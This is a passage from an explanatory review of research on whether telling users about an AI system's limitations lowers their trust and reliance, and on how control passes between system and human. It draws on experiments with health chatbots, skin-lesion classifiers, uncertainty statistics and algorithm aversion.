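# Does openness about an AI system's limitations reduce user trust, and how should control pass between system and human?

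## What are trust, reliance and handoff, and how are they measured?

Research on trust in automation examines how people decide whether to depend on a machine, and what goes wrong when they depend on it too much or too little. Early work focused on pilots, ship crews and plant operators. Much of the newer work focuses on AI systems that give advice. For example, a program estimates whether a skin lesion is cancerous or whether a borrower will repay, and a person then decides what to do. These systems make mistakes, and their designers must decide how much to tell users about those mistakes. A limitation disclosure is any message that tells users where, how often or why a system errs, such as a note in the manual that it is less accurate on blurred photographs, or a confidence score beside each answer. Designers often fear that such messages will reduce users' trust.

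Testing whether openness reduces trust requires separating how people feel about a system from what they do with its output, since people often use "trust" to mean both. It also requires asking who decides when the system is unsure. A handoff is any passing of control over a decision or task between system and human, in either direction. Openness and handoff are linked in practice because a warning that the system may be wrong on a case helps most when someone else can take over the case.

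### Trust and trustworthiness

Most later work starts from the definition in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust in a machine is therefore relevant only when something depends on it.

Lee and See place trust, as an attitude, in a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, a pilot learns that the autopilot copes well with crosswinds (belief), comes to trust it (attitude), plans to leave it on (intention) and leaves it on (behaviour). This final behaviour is reliance. Other factors, such as a heavy workload, the pilot's confidence in flying by hand, or too little time to switch the automation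 on, can keep trust from leading to reliance. Lee and See therefore write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, which Lee and See equate with its capability. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, likewise distinguish trust, a psychological state of the user, from system properties such as competence and reliability. Trust calibration is how closely the user's trust matches those properties. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it.

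Too much trust and too little have both done damage. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits. Less trust would have helped the crew but made things worse in the mills, so judging whether a fall in trust is good or bad requires knowing how capable the system is and how much people trusted it beforehand.

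Lee and See also describe two properties of trust besides its average level. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the machine as a whole. A user with good specificity might trust a skin-lesion program on sharp photographs and distrust it on blurred ones. A general readiness to trust is not necessarily a problem. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues that Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a complacency scale caught 53.4% of automation failures in one condition, compared with 18.7% for the others. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine's performance.

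### The four outcomes of advice

Reliance covers accepting, changing or rejecting a system's output. If each piece of advice is either right or wrong, and the person either accepts or rejects it, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

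Automation bias and algorithm aversion push people towards the two errors. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it, or to miss problems it doesn't flag. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than people.

How often people accept an AI's advice shows little about whether they accept the right advice and reject the wrong advice. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with ten yes/no decisions, in which the AI is right on seven and a person follows seven of its recommendations. The person's rate of following advice matches the AI's accuracy, yet they may get 10, 8, 6 or 4 decisions right, depending on which recommendations they follow. If they cannot tell right advice from wrong, their expected accuracy is 58%, because they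 keep 70% of the right recommendations (49 percentage points) and overturn 30% of the wrong ones (9 percentage points). The paper also proves that, as long as the AI does better than chance on yes/no questions, a person who cannot tell its good advice from its bad will on average do no better than the AI alone.

### An example with 100 cases

If an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases and a user working alone is right on 60, a user who accepts all of the AI's answers gets 80 right.

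Now suppose the designer adds a general warning that the system makes mistakes, which is true but doesn't show which cases are at risk. The user responds by choosing 30 cases, effectively at random, to decide alone. The AI gets 80% of the other 70 right, which is 56, and the user gets 60% of the 30 right, which is 18. The total is 74 correct decisions, six fewer than before.

Suppose instead that the system marks 30 particular cases as doubtful and is right on only 15 of them. It must then be right on 65 of the remaining 70. The user decides those 30 cases and again gets 18 right, so the pair gets 83 right in total. That is more than either would get right alone, which researchers call synergy.

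Moving a batch of cases from the AI to the user changes the score by the size of the batch multiplied by the difference between the user's accuracy and the AI's on that batch. For the random batch, the change is 30 × (60% − 80%) = −6. For the doubtful batch, it is 30 × (60% − 50%) = +3. The user relies on the AI for 70 cases both times, so counting accepted advice would not distinguish the harmful warning from the useful cue.

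The favorable result assumes that the user is still right on 60% of the doubtful cases. This may not hold, because cases that are hard for a machine, such as blurred photographs, are often hard for people too. If the user is right on only half of the 30 doubtful cases, the total is 65 + 15 = 80 and the gain disappears. If the user is right on fewer than half, the cue makes the total worse. The cue also has to pick out the right cases, which depends on the system's confidence being calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time.

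In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a formal measure of reliance that compares people's performance to the best they could achieve by combining their own predictions with the AI's recommendations. They separate the shortfall caused by relying on the AI too much or too little overall from the shortfall caused by misjudging which cases to rely on it for.

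### How studies measure trust

Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), for example, users rated twelve statements from 1 to 7 after each task, including that the system is dependable, that it is deceptive, and that they are familiar with it. The twelve-item Trust in Automation Scale is a common questionnaire of this kind. According to the review *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), McGrath and colleagues validated it for current AI applications and also made a three-item version. Scores on both versions changed when they varied how trustworthy the system was, and the short version predicted people's intention to rely on the system, which is not the same as actual reliance.

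The wording of a trust questionnaire can affect its results. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measured trust with four items, including "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind." This item is a poor fit for a program that spots fake hotel reviews, and a user could reasonably score it low while thinking the program accurate.

Results also depend on whether people rate the whole system or single answers. Ventura and colleagues had 418 people in the UK assess 15 AI predictions about skin lesions. Participants filled in a 30-item trust questionnaire before and after the task, and used sliders to rate trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy on every case. The questionnaire was less sensitive than the sliders to differences in what the researchers had told participants at the start. But the three sliders correlated at between 0.87 and 0.93,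 so they measured more or less the same thing, and participants may not distinguish trust from trustworthiness as the theory does.

### How studies measure reliance

Researchers measure reliance by looking at users' decisions. The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the system's. It counts users as relying on the system even if they would have reached the same answer anyway. Many experiments therefore have participants decide alone, see the system's advice, and decide again. Researchers can then calculate the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the system's answer.

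Neither fraction accounts for whether the advice was right, so Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that do. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the user switched to the AI's advice, out of those where the user was initially wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the user kept their own answer, out of those where the user was initially right and the advice was wrong. A perfect user scores 1 on both. The measures exclude cases where the user and the AI agree from the start, because those cases don't show whether the user relied on the AI or on themselves.

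Reporting results for both good and bad advice helps show whether people can tell the two apart. In an art task in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice cut accuracy on the affected trials by about 17 percentage points. The participants who held up best on those trials tended to do worse on the trials where the AI was right (a correlation of −0.42), so some of their apparent resistance to bad advice was probably a general reluctance to take advice.

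In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined a photo-based and a specification-based assessment. Some participants could see the two assessments separately. When the assessments visibly agreed, people followed the AI more, although the AI was, by design, right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. People accepted more right advice and more wrong advice, and got no better at spotting errors.

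Two-step experiments also have drawbacks. The first guess can anchor the second, and, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out, many real workplaces show the recommendation straight away. Studies also define overreliance differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten counted any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, while another ten used the paired measures from Schemmer and colleagues. A user who starts wrong, gets wrong advice and ends wrong is overreliant by the first definition but is not counted by the paired measures, so overreliance rates from different studies are often not comparable. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so their results may not apply to doctors or pilots.

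### Why trust and reliance come apart

People can rely on advice from a source they distrust. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. In their experiment, 200 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was right on half of the selected reviews. One group also saw highlights on the words that had weighed most in the AI's prediction. Relative AI reliance was 39% in that group and 30% in the other, a difference right at the usual threshold for statistical significance, while relative self-reliance barely differed. Reported trust was nearly the same, at 4.40 out of 7 with the highlights and 4.45 without, so the trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference in reliance.

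The gap between trust and reliance can be much wider. Students in the interviews and think-aloud sessions of *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained about the AI's hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts but relied on them less, partly because of social barriers. Interviews like these can show how this gap arises, but not how common it is.

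"Trust" covers several attitudes, and only some of them bear on people's decisions. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), between 38% and 44% of participants switched from approving to rejecting a proposal after talking to an AI. Of the kinds of trust the researchers measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, and it was a weak predictor compared with the participant's starting position. Disclosing an AI's limitations could therefore lower a trust score but leave decisions unchanged, or change decisions without affecting the score.

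### Forms of handoff

Control can pass between system and person in four main ways:

- Deferral: the system passes a whole case to a person instead of deciding it, as when a screening program sends an unclear scan to a radiologist.
- Override: a person sets aside or changes the system's recommendation, as when a loan officer approves an applicant whom the program scored as too risky.
- Takeover: a person resumes control of a task that the system is carrying out, often after a signal known as a takeover request. The standard case is a car that drives itself until it meets conditions it cannot handle.
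- Approval: an AI agent, meaning a program that carries out tasks such as sending email or editing files, asks for permission before it acts. The request is an approval prompt.

Deferrals, takeover requests and approval prompts make different demands on the person. A radiologist who receives a deferred scan can start from scratch and take as long as the scan needs. A driver who gets a takeover request may have been looking elsewhere and has to act quickly. Someone answering an approval prompt makes a single decision in a task the agent otherwise controls, and may not have followed the earlier steps.

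*The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) treats trust as the basis on which drivers choose when to use the automation and when to drive themselves. A driver with too much trust may switch it on in conditions it cannot handle, and one with too little may never switch it on.

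## Does telling people about an AI's limitations lower their trust?

Few experiments have tested this directly, and their results differ. In a 2026 study of health chatbots, detailed warnings clearly lowered trust. In a 2026 study of a skin-lesion program, people who learned about one of its weaknesses trusted its predictions at least as much as people who did not. However, the two studies used very different warnings and comparison groups.

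### Warnings about health chatbots

Many chatbots show a line such as "AI can make mistakes" below the conversation. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared that line with more detailed warnings. They randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. One group saw only the generic line, while the other four first read cards about the risks of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each card named one risk, gave an example of a health conversation, and explained why the chatbot's reply might be inappropriate.

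Two of the four groups read about risks of LLMs in general, and two read about risks specific to health. One group in each pair also got cards on how LLMs work, for example that they generate text by probability and that their claims are hard to trace to a source. Everyone then read the same five scripted conversations, on diabetes, depressive feelings, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating.

The researchers measured trust with 11 statements rated from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 3.13 in the group that saw only the generic line and 2.73 in the groups that read the cards. The difference is 0.45 standard deviations (d = −0.45), which by convention falls between a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5). People who read the cards gave lower ratings on every part of the questionnaire. They thought LLMs less competent, less honest and less interested in their well-being, and were less willing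 to rely on them, share information with them or follow their advice.

The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones (d = −0.26), even though both sets used health conversations as examples. Explaining how LLMs work may have lowered trust a little further (d = −0.21), but this effect was not statistically significant in the main test (p = 0.07).

Zhou and colleagues had also predicted that the cards would make people more confident in deciding when to use an LLM for health questions. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, but the difference was not significant. Many participants wrote that they would be careful and check important information, but few said what they would check or how. One participant concluded that LLMs' unreliability "seems to make it useless or require a structured way of using it".

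The effect also depended on the task. Participants rated how comfortable they would be using an LLM and using ordinary web search for five kinds of task. The cards shifted their preference towards search for medical questions (d = −0.29) and for help with managing a condition or impairment (d = −0.30). They made no measurable difference to preferences for lifestyle advice or companionship, and companionship was the only task for which people preferred the LLM in all five groups. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people judge medical answers by their accuracy but value a companion for being available and nonjudgmental, qualities they can notice more easily than the risks on the cards.

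Every participant in the comparison group saw the generic line, so the experiment can't show whether that line itself lowers trust. The people who read the cards also spent several minutes thinking about how chatbots fail, and rated how important each risk was, just before they answered the trust questions, so the experiment compares a short lesson with the generic line. And since nobody measured how good the chatbots' health advice was, it's unclear whether 2.73 is closer to the right level of trust than 3.13.

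### Disclaimers in a classroom

An older experiment did include a group that saw no notice. Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, gave students in a Canadian university database course a tutor built on GPT-4, an LLM that newer models have since surpassed. For about half of the 199 students, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to double-check the answer. After using the tutor, these students did not trust it significantly less than the others did.

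This result is hard to generalize for two reasons. The students were skeptical from the start, rating their trust in the accuracy and reliability of chatbots' responses at an average of 3.15 out of 7, so trust may not have had far to fall. The tutor was also bad at the main question in the assignment. Students answered it alone and then revised their answer with the tutor's help, and their scores fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point out of 7. Scores fell by 0.05 among students who saw the reminders and by 0.14 among those who did not, a difference that was close to significant (p = 0.06). The reminders may therefore have changed what students did with bad advice without changing how much they said they trusted the tutor.

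Bo and colleagues also tested the effect of telling students what the tutor was for. Some students saw the developers' full instructions to the tutor, and others saw a short summary of its goals and restrictions. Before using the tutor, students in these groups raised their ratings of how helpful it would be by 0.36 points, compared with 0.03 in the control group. After using it, they lowered their ratings by 1.28 points, compared with 0.83 in the control group. Describing a system's purpose can apparently raise expectations that the system doesn't meet, even when the description includes restrictions.

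### A specific weakness in a skin-lesion program

The skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues tested a more concrete disclosure. Participants received one of five introductions to the program:

- no example predictions
- two examples in which the program was confident
- two examples in which it was unconfident
- one example of each
- one example of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could change the prediction a lot although the lesion was the same

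People who saw the demonstration rated their trust in single predictions at about 73 out of 100 on average, compared with about 67 for people who saw no examples. The gap is roughly half a standard deviation, similar in size to the effect in the chatbot study but in the opposite direction.

The demonstration group had also seen examples, so its higher trust can't be attributed to the admission itself. A better comparison is with the group that saw one example of each kind, which differed only in not seeing the demonstration. Trust was about two points higher with the demonstration, but the difference was not significant. With around 84 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it found no sign that showing people a real weakness reduced their trust.

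The researchers were more interested in trust calibration, which they measured by comparing each person's ratings with six benchmarks, including the program's overall accuracy and the share of melanomas it caught among the cases that person saw. Telling people about the limitation was the only introduction that repeatedly made a difference, and only for ratings of single cases. Even for those ratings, the people who saw the demonstration differed significantly from those who saw no examples on only three of the six benchmarks for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. Ventura and colleagues call the differences between these two groups inconsistent and consider their hypothesis, that disclosing limitations calibrates trust best, only partly confirmed.

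The cases people saw seemed to matter much more than the introductions. Each participant judged one of five sets of 15 cases. The set accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far participants' trust was from the benchmarks, and the introductions added only about 3%. Some of this gap comes from how the researchers defined calibration. Most of the benchmarks changed from set to set, so the same trust rating could count as well calibrated for one set and badly calibrated for another. For the raw trust ratings, the sets accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the introductions added 5.4%.

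Participants also never learned which predictions were wrong. The sets could influence them only through what was on the screen: a melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction, and a map of the areas that influenced it. This may be why trust became no better calibrated over the 15 cases.

### Choosing between good and bad systems

In the experiments so far, people learned about the limits of one system or one type of system. Disclosure can also help people choose between systems. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested this in an artificial market in *When Life Gives You AI*. Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions about skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

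Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy label for each system. Every system with a low label was bad, but a third of the bad systems had a high label, like a product that does well on a benchmark but poorly in real use.

The labels did not significantly change how often people delegated. People delegated about 60% of decisions when three of the ten systems were bad, 48% when six were bad and 33% when nine were bad. Those who saw the labels chose bad systems less often in all three cases, and earned more from correct answers when three or six systems were bad.

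The labels helped less as bad systems became more common because a smaller share of the systems with a high label were good. When three of the ten systems are bad, eight have a high label and seven of those are good. When nine are bad, four have a high label and only one of those is good. Someone who picks one of those four at random will be right about 34% of the time (a quarter of 90% plus three quarters of 15%), well below the 55% or so that the researchers expected people to manage alone. People in that market would have done better to ignore the AI systems, but many did not.

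A smaller group of 30 people got full information in the market with nine bad systems, so they could identify the one good system with certainty. They delegated 57.7% of their decisions, significantly more than the people who saw only names. Learning that most of the systems were bad therefore increased their use of AI, because they could tell which one was good. They still made over 40% of the decisions themselves, although the good system was probably much more accurate than they were. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

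The experiment measured delegation rather than trust, but it shows that openness can reduce reliance on a weak system without reducing reliance on AI as a whole.

### People who admit uncertainty

There is much more research on whether human experts and institutions lose trust when they admit uncertainty. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments and a field test on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. They asked separately about trust in a number and trust in the people who had produced it.

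In the first experiment, some participants read about an official estimate that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the estimate was somewhat uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. Other groups read about tigers in India or global warming, with similar results. On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Only the sentence lowered trust significantly. Trust in the writers of the report averaged 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, respectively. In the three later experiments, the sentence again lowered trust in the number but did not significantly lower trust in the source.

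Surprisingly, halving or doubling the range didn't change how uncertain people thought the number was. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect on trust or on how uncertain people thought the number was, so they probably hadn't registered it as a warning. When a chatbot's standard disclaimer doesn't lower trust, the reason may be the same.

The BBC test used a real article about the unemployment rate. Some readers saw the rate given as 3.9%, and others saw an estimated 3.9% with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted it, and the statisticians behind it, about as much as other readers did.

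Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding a range (10% to 34%) lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of 7, and adding a sentence about uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. The range had no significant effect on trust in the source, but the sentence lowered it by 0.12. The effects on trust in the number were similar in most countries. The main exception was South Korea, where the range had a larger effect. In a second study, 2,309 people in the UK read about current or forecast deaths. The sentence again lowered trust in the number, but the range did not, and neither affected trust in the source. The results were no worse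 for forecasts than for current figures.

Reviews of this research found similar results. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experiments, 23 of which had null results, and found no overall effect on trust in the source. The seven experiments without major design flaws gave the same result. Common flaws were control messages that also contained uncertainty, which would make any effect harder to detect, and invented communicators, which most of the studies used. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) reviewed 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge made communicators slightly more credible (d = 0.09).

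### Do these results carry over to AI?

Findings about ranges around statistics carry over best to messages about a single answer. A range shows how far one figure could be off, so readers can trust the figure less without trusting the statistics office less. The closest equivalent in an AI system is a confidence score or a hedge such as "I'm not sure" attached to one answer. The cards about health chatbots described ways the source itself fails, which is more like a statistics office listing its past mistakes. Studies of ranges can't be used to predict the effect of that kind of message.

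Who gives the warning may also matter. According to *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*, a report on trials of medical websites, admitting uncertainty can make a source seem more honest but, to some people, less competent. These effects could cancel out, which would fit the many null results. The chatbot cards came from researchers, not from a chatbot or the company behind it, so participants saw no admission that might have made the chatbot seem more honest. They rated LLMs lower on honesty as well as competence. None of the AI experiments above compared a company's own admission with the same warning from outsiders, and the company's version might reduce trust less.

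The sources' existing reputations also differed. Readers of the BBC article rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.28 out of 7, and an institution with that standing can probably admit some doubt without losing much trust. The students in the database course trusted chatbots much less to begin with.

Nearly all of these studies, with humans and with AI, also measured trust only once, minutes after the message. They therefore miss a possible benefit of openness, that it prepares people for later bad news. Batteux and colleagues tested this with announcements about COVID-19 vaccines in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. Participants read either a confident or an uncertain announcement, then learned that the vaccine worked less well than stated. Trust in the government's representative generally fell then, but it fell less among people who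 had read the uncertain version, according to a summary in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*.

### Disclosing that AI was used

People sometimes cite a different finding as evidence that openness about AI reduces trust. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, ran 13 experiments in which a person or organization, such as a supervisor, professor, analyst or investment fund, did or did not disclose using AI in their work. Participants consistently had less trust in those who disclosed it. This held whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and for several wordings. The effect was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

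These experiments measured trust in the person who used the AI, not trust in the AI. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to people seeing the use of AI as a less legitimate way to do the job. A disclosure of limitations usually tells someone who already knows they are dealing with an AI how well it works. A bank may therefore lose trust for one reason when it tells customers "an AI wrote this letter" and for another when it adds "and it may contain errors." The size of the first loss can't be used to estimate the second.

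Staying silent about AI use is also risky, because people lost more trust when a third party exposed their use of AI than when they disclosed it themselves.

### How much trust falls, and whose

The table puts the effects on a common scale. The last column converts d into the share of people without the message who trusted more than the average person who received it, assuming scores follow a bell curve. A message with no effect would give 50%.

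| Message | Trust in | d | Share trusting more without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards on the risks of LLMs, instead of a one-line notice (Zhou and colleagues) | LLMs for health information | −0.45 | 67% |
| Reminder to double-check, after replies (Bo and colleagues) | The tutor | no significant effect | – |
| Demonstration of a specific weakness, added to examples (Ventura and colleagues) | Single predictions | no significant effect | – |
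| Vague sentence about uncertainty (van der Bles and colleagues) | The number | −0.55 | 71% |
| Vague sentence about uncertainty (van der Bles and colleagues) | The source | −0.21 | 58% |
| Numerical range (van der Bles and colleagues) | The number | −0.15 | 56% |
| Numerical range (van der Bles and colleagues) | The source | −0.03 | 51% |

Trust falls most when people read a long description of how a whole class of systems can do harm, or are told that something is uncertain but not how uncertain. Giving a range reduces trust very little. In the one experiment that tested it, showing people a specific weakness also reduced trust very little. Even the largest effects are moderate. After reading several cards about the dangers of health chatbots, about a third of people still trusted the chatbots more than the average person who had seen only the generic line.

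The cards affected some people differently from others. Before the experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave participants a two-question quiz about LLMs. Among people who saw only the generic line, the lowest scorers trusted LLMs most and were the most confident about when to rely on them. The cards lowered trust more among low scorers, bringing their trust closer to that of high scorers. Only the high scorers became more confident about when to use an LLM. People who said they don't enjoy analytical thinking became less confident after reading the cards.

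Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a correction of misplaced trust. This interpretation is correct only if the high scorers trusted LLMs about the right amount, which two quiz questions can't establish. The differences also come from ten exploratory tests, and a standard correction for that many tests would require a p-value below 0.005. The result for literacy and confidence meets that threshold (p = 0.001), but the result for literacy and trust (p = 0.033) does not.

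The effect may also depend on what people already believe. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) asked 600 people in the US how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. Each person then read that the vaccines either were or were not linked to a form of facial paralysis, with or without an admission that the evidence was uncertain. The admission lowered trust in the information and its source when the evidence fitted people's beliefs, but raised it when the evidence contradicted them. A second experiment, with 1,001 people and claims about extreme weather, had the same result.

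The experiments on statistics found no such pattern, even for immigration figures, and Dries and colleagues suggest that the messages tested may not have been controversial enough. Where the pattern does occur, an average effect near zero could hide losses among some people and gains among others. If it also occurs with AI, a program that admits doubt when it tells someone that a mole is harmless would lose trust among people who already thought so and gain trust among people who feared it was dangerous.

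## What happens to trust once users see the AI make a mistake?

Users' trust depends on what they see for themselves as well as on what they read in a disclosure. In the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, the cases people judged influenced them more than the introduction they read, even though nobody told them which predictions were wrong. When people do find out that a prediction was wrong, one mistake can reduce their trust more than a page of warnings would.

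### The original algorithm aversion experiments

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on how seeing a forecasting algorithm perform affects people's willingness to use it. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They used data about real past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, to predict how each one had ranked among their classmates. The researchers told them that a statistical model built from the same kind of data also predicted these rankings.

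One group made 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each. A second group saw the model's 15 forecasts and the true results, a third saw both sets, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants, and earned a $1 bonus for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

In all four experiments in which Dietvorst and colleagues varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it over human forecasts. These included two experiments in which people ranked US states by air passengers and one in which the alternative was another participant's forecasts. The human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% more in the air travel task. Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even they were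 less likely to bet on the model than people who had not seen its forecasts, and the difference was significant in three of the four experiments.

In the first experiment, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.49 for those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

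Unrealistic expectations may be part of the explanation. In the largest experiment, people who had seen no forecasts thought the model would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six right. Telling them the real figure at the start might have softened the disappointment. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test this, nor did they test their own suggestion that transparency could instead put people off an algorithm if it makes clear that the algorithm will err.

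In these experiments, people who had not seen the model perform were more confident in its forecasts than in the human ones, so the results don't show that people dislike algorithms in general. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) notes that others have cited the paper on these experiments as if it measured how often people use algorithms, when it is about the effect of seeing one err. Participants also had to choose entirely between the model's forecasts and the human ones. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by the same researchers, reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

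### Severe mistakes, late mistakes and recovery

The kind of mistake matters too. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people went through 14 images with an AI classifier. Some acted as military operators looking for security risks, and others as social media moderators looking for images harmful to children. The classifier made either no mistakes or one mistake, which came at the start, at the end or at a random point. Every mistake was a false alarm, either severe or minor. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 at the end.

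Trust averaged 3.27 in the groups assigned minor mistakes and 3.03 in those assigned severe ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, after a severe mistake on the last image. In the military version, that one mistake left trust 0.85 points lower than in a group that saw no mistakes, although the classifier had been right 13 times in a row. "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one," one participant wrote. The cards about health chatbots lowered trust by 0.40 on a scale of the same length but with different questions. In the social media version, there were no significant differences between the groups.

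Freel and colleagues conclude that late, severe errors damage trust the most, but the evidence that late errors do more damage than early ones is weaker than that suggests. Trust averaged 3.01 after a mistake on the last image and 3.11 after one on the first, a small gap. None of the significant comparisons are between a severe early mistake and an equally severe late one, which would isolate the effect of timing. With about 23 people in each of 16 groups, the experiment would probably have missed all but a large difference. The earlier robot studies they review also have mixed results on whether early or late failures are worse.

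Participants' comments suggest why timing could matter. Some moderators who saw a mistake on the first image said that the correct answers afterwards had won them over. A mistake on the last image leaves no time for that, and participants remember it most clearly when they fill in the questionnaire. The military participants were less forgiving, and some stayed wary after an early severe mistake however well the classifier did later.

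Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues followed the recovery of trust for longer in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Their participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned whether they were correct. For one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong but had confidence scores of 70% or more.

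This group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw only sensible confidence scores. From the 41st answer on, at least 25 answers after the last bad one, they still bet 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8 in the other group. By then they judged the answers almost as well as the other group (90% correct against 92%), so their bets recovered more slowly than their judgment. A single confidently wrong answer had no significant effect on bets. Bets are an imperfect measure of trust, since people could also bet that the AI was wrong.

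### Stated accuracy against observed accuracy

A designer might hope that a good accuracy figure, or a confidence score beside each answer, would outweigh a disappointing experience. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, compared the three kinds of information directly. They asked 1,224 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their date again, with advice from a machine learning model. The researchers varied

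- the model's confidence scores (all between 50% and 80%, or all between 80% and 100%)
- the accuracy they announced at the start (60% or 90%)
- the model's actual accuracy on the first 20 predictions (55% or 95%), which participants learned only after finishing them.

Participants then made 20 more predictions. The model gave everyone the same advice on these, so any difference in how people used it came from the scores and figures they had seen. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

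| Higher value of | Belief that predictions were right | Switching to the model's answer | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 0.56 | no reliable effect | no reliable effect |
| Announced accuracy | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not reliable) |
| Observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The accuracy people observed had by far the strongest effect on what they did. High confidence scores made them think the predictions were more likely to be right, but did not make them follow the advice more often. Announcing a higher accuracy made people switch to the model's answer more often and report more trust only if the model then performed well, as *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) had already found.

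The sample of 20 predictions was quite informative in this experiment, although Rechkemmer and Yin worry that people put too much weight on so few. If the cases are independent and of the same kind, a model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer out of 20 right less than once in 10,000 tries. People who learned that a "90%" model had scored 55% therefore had good reason to doubt the announced figure. The concern is more serious when the gap is small, because a model that is right 90% of the time could easily score 80% on 20 predictions by chance.

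The participants saw a summary score but not which predictions were wrong. The task was also hard for them, as they got only about 54% of the first 20 right on their own, and little was at stake, so experts might weigh the same information differently.

### Mistakes that users never discover

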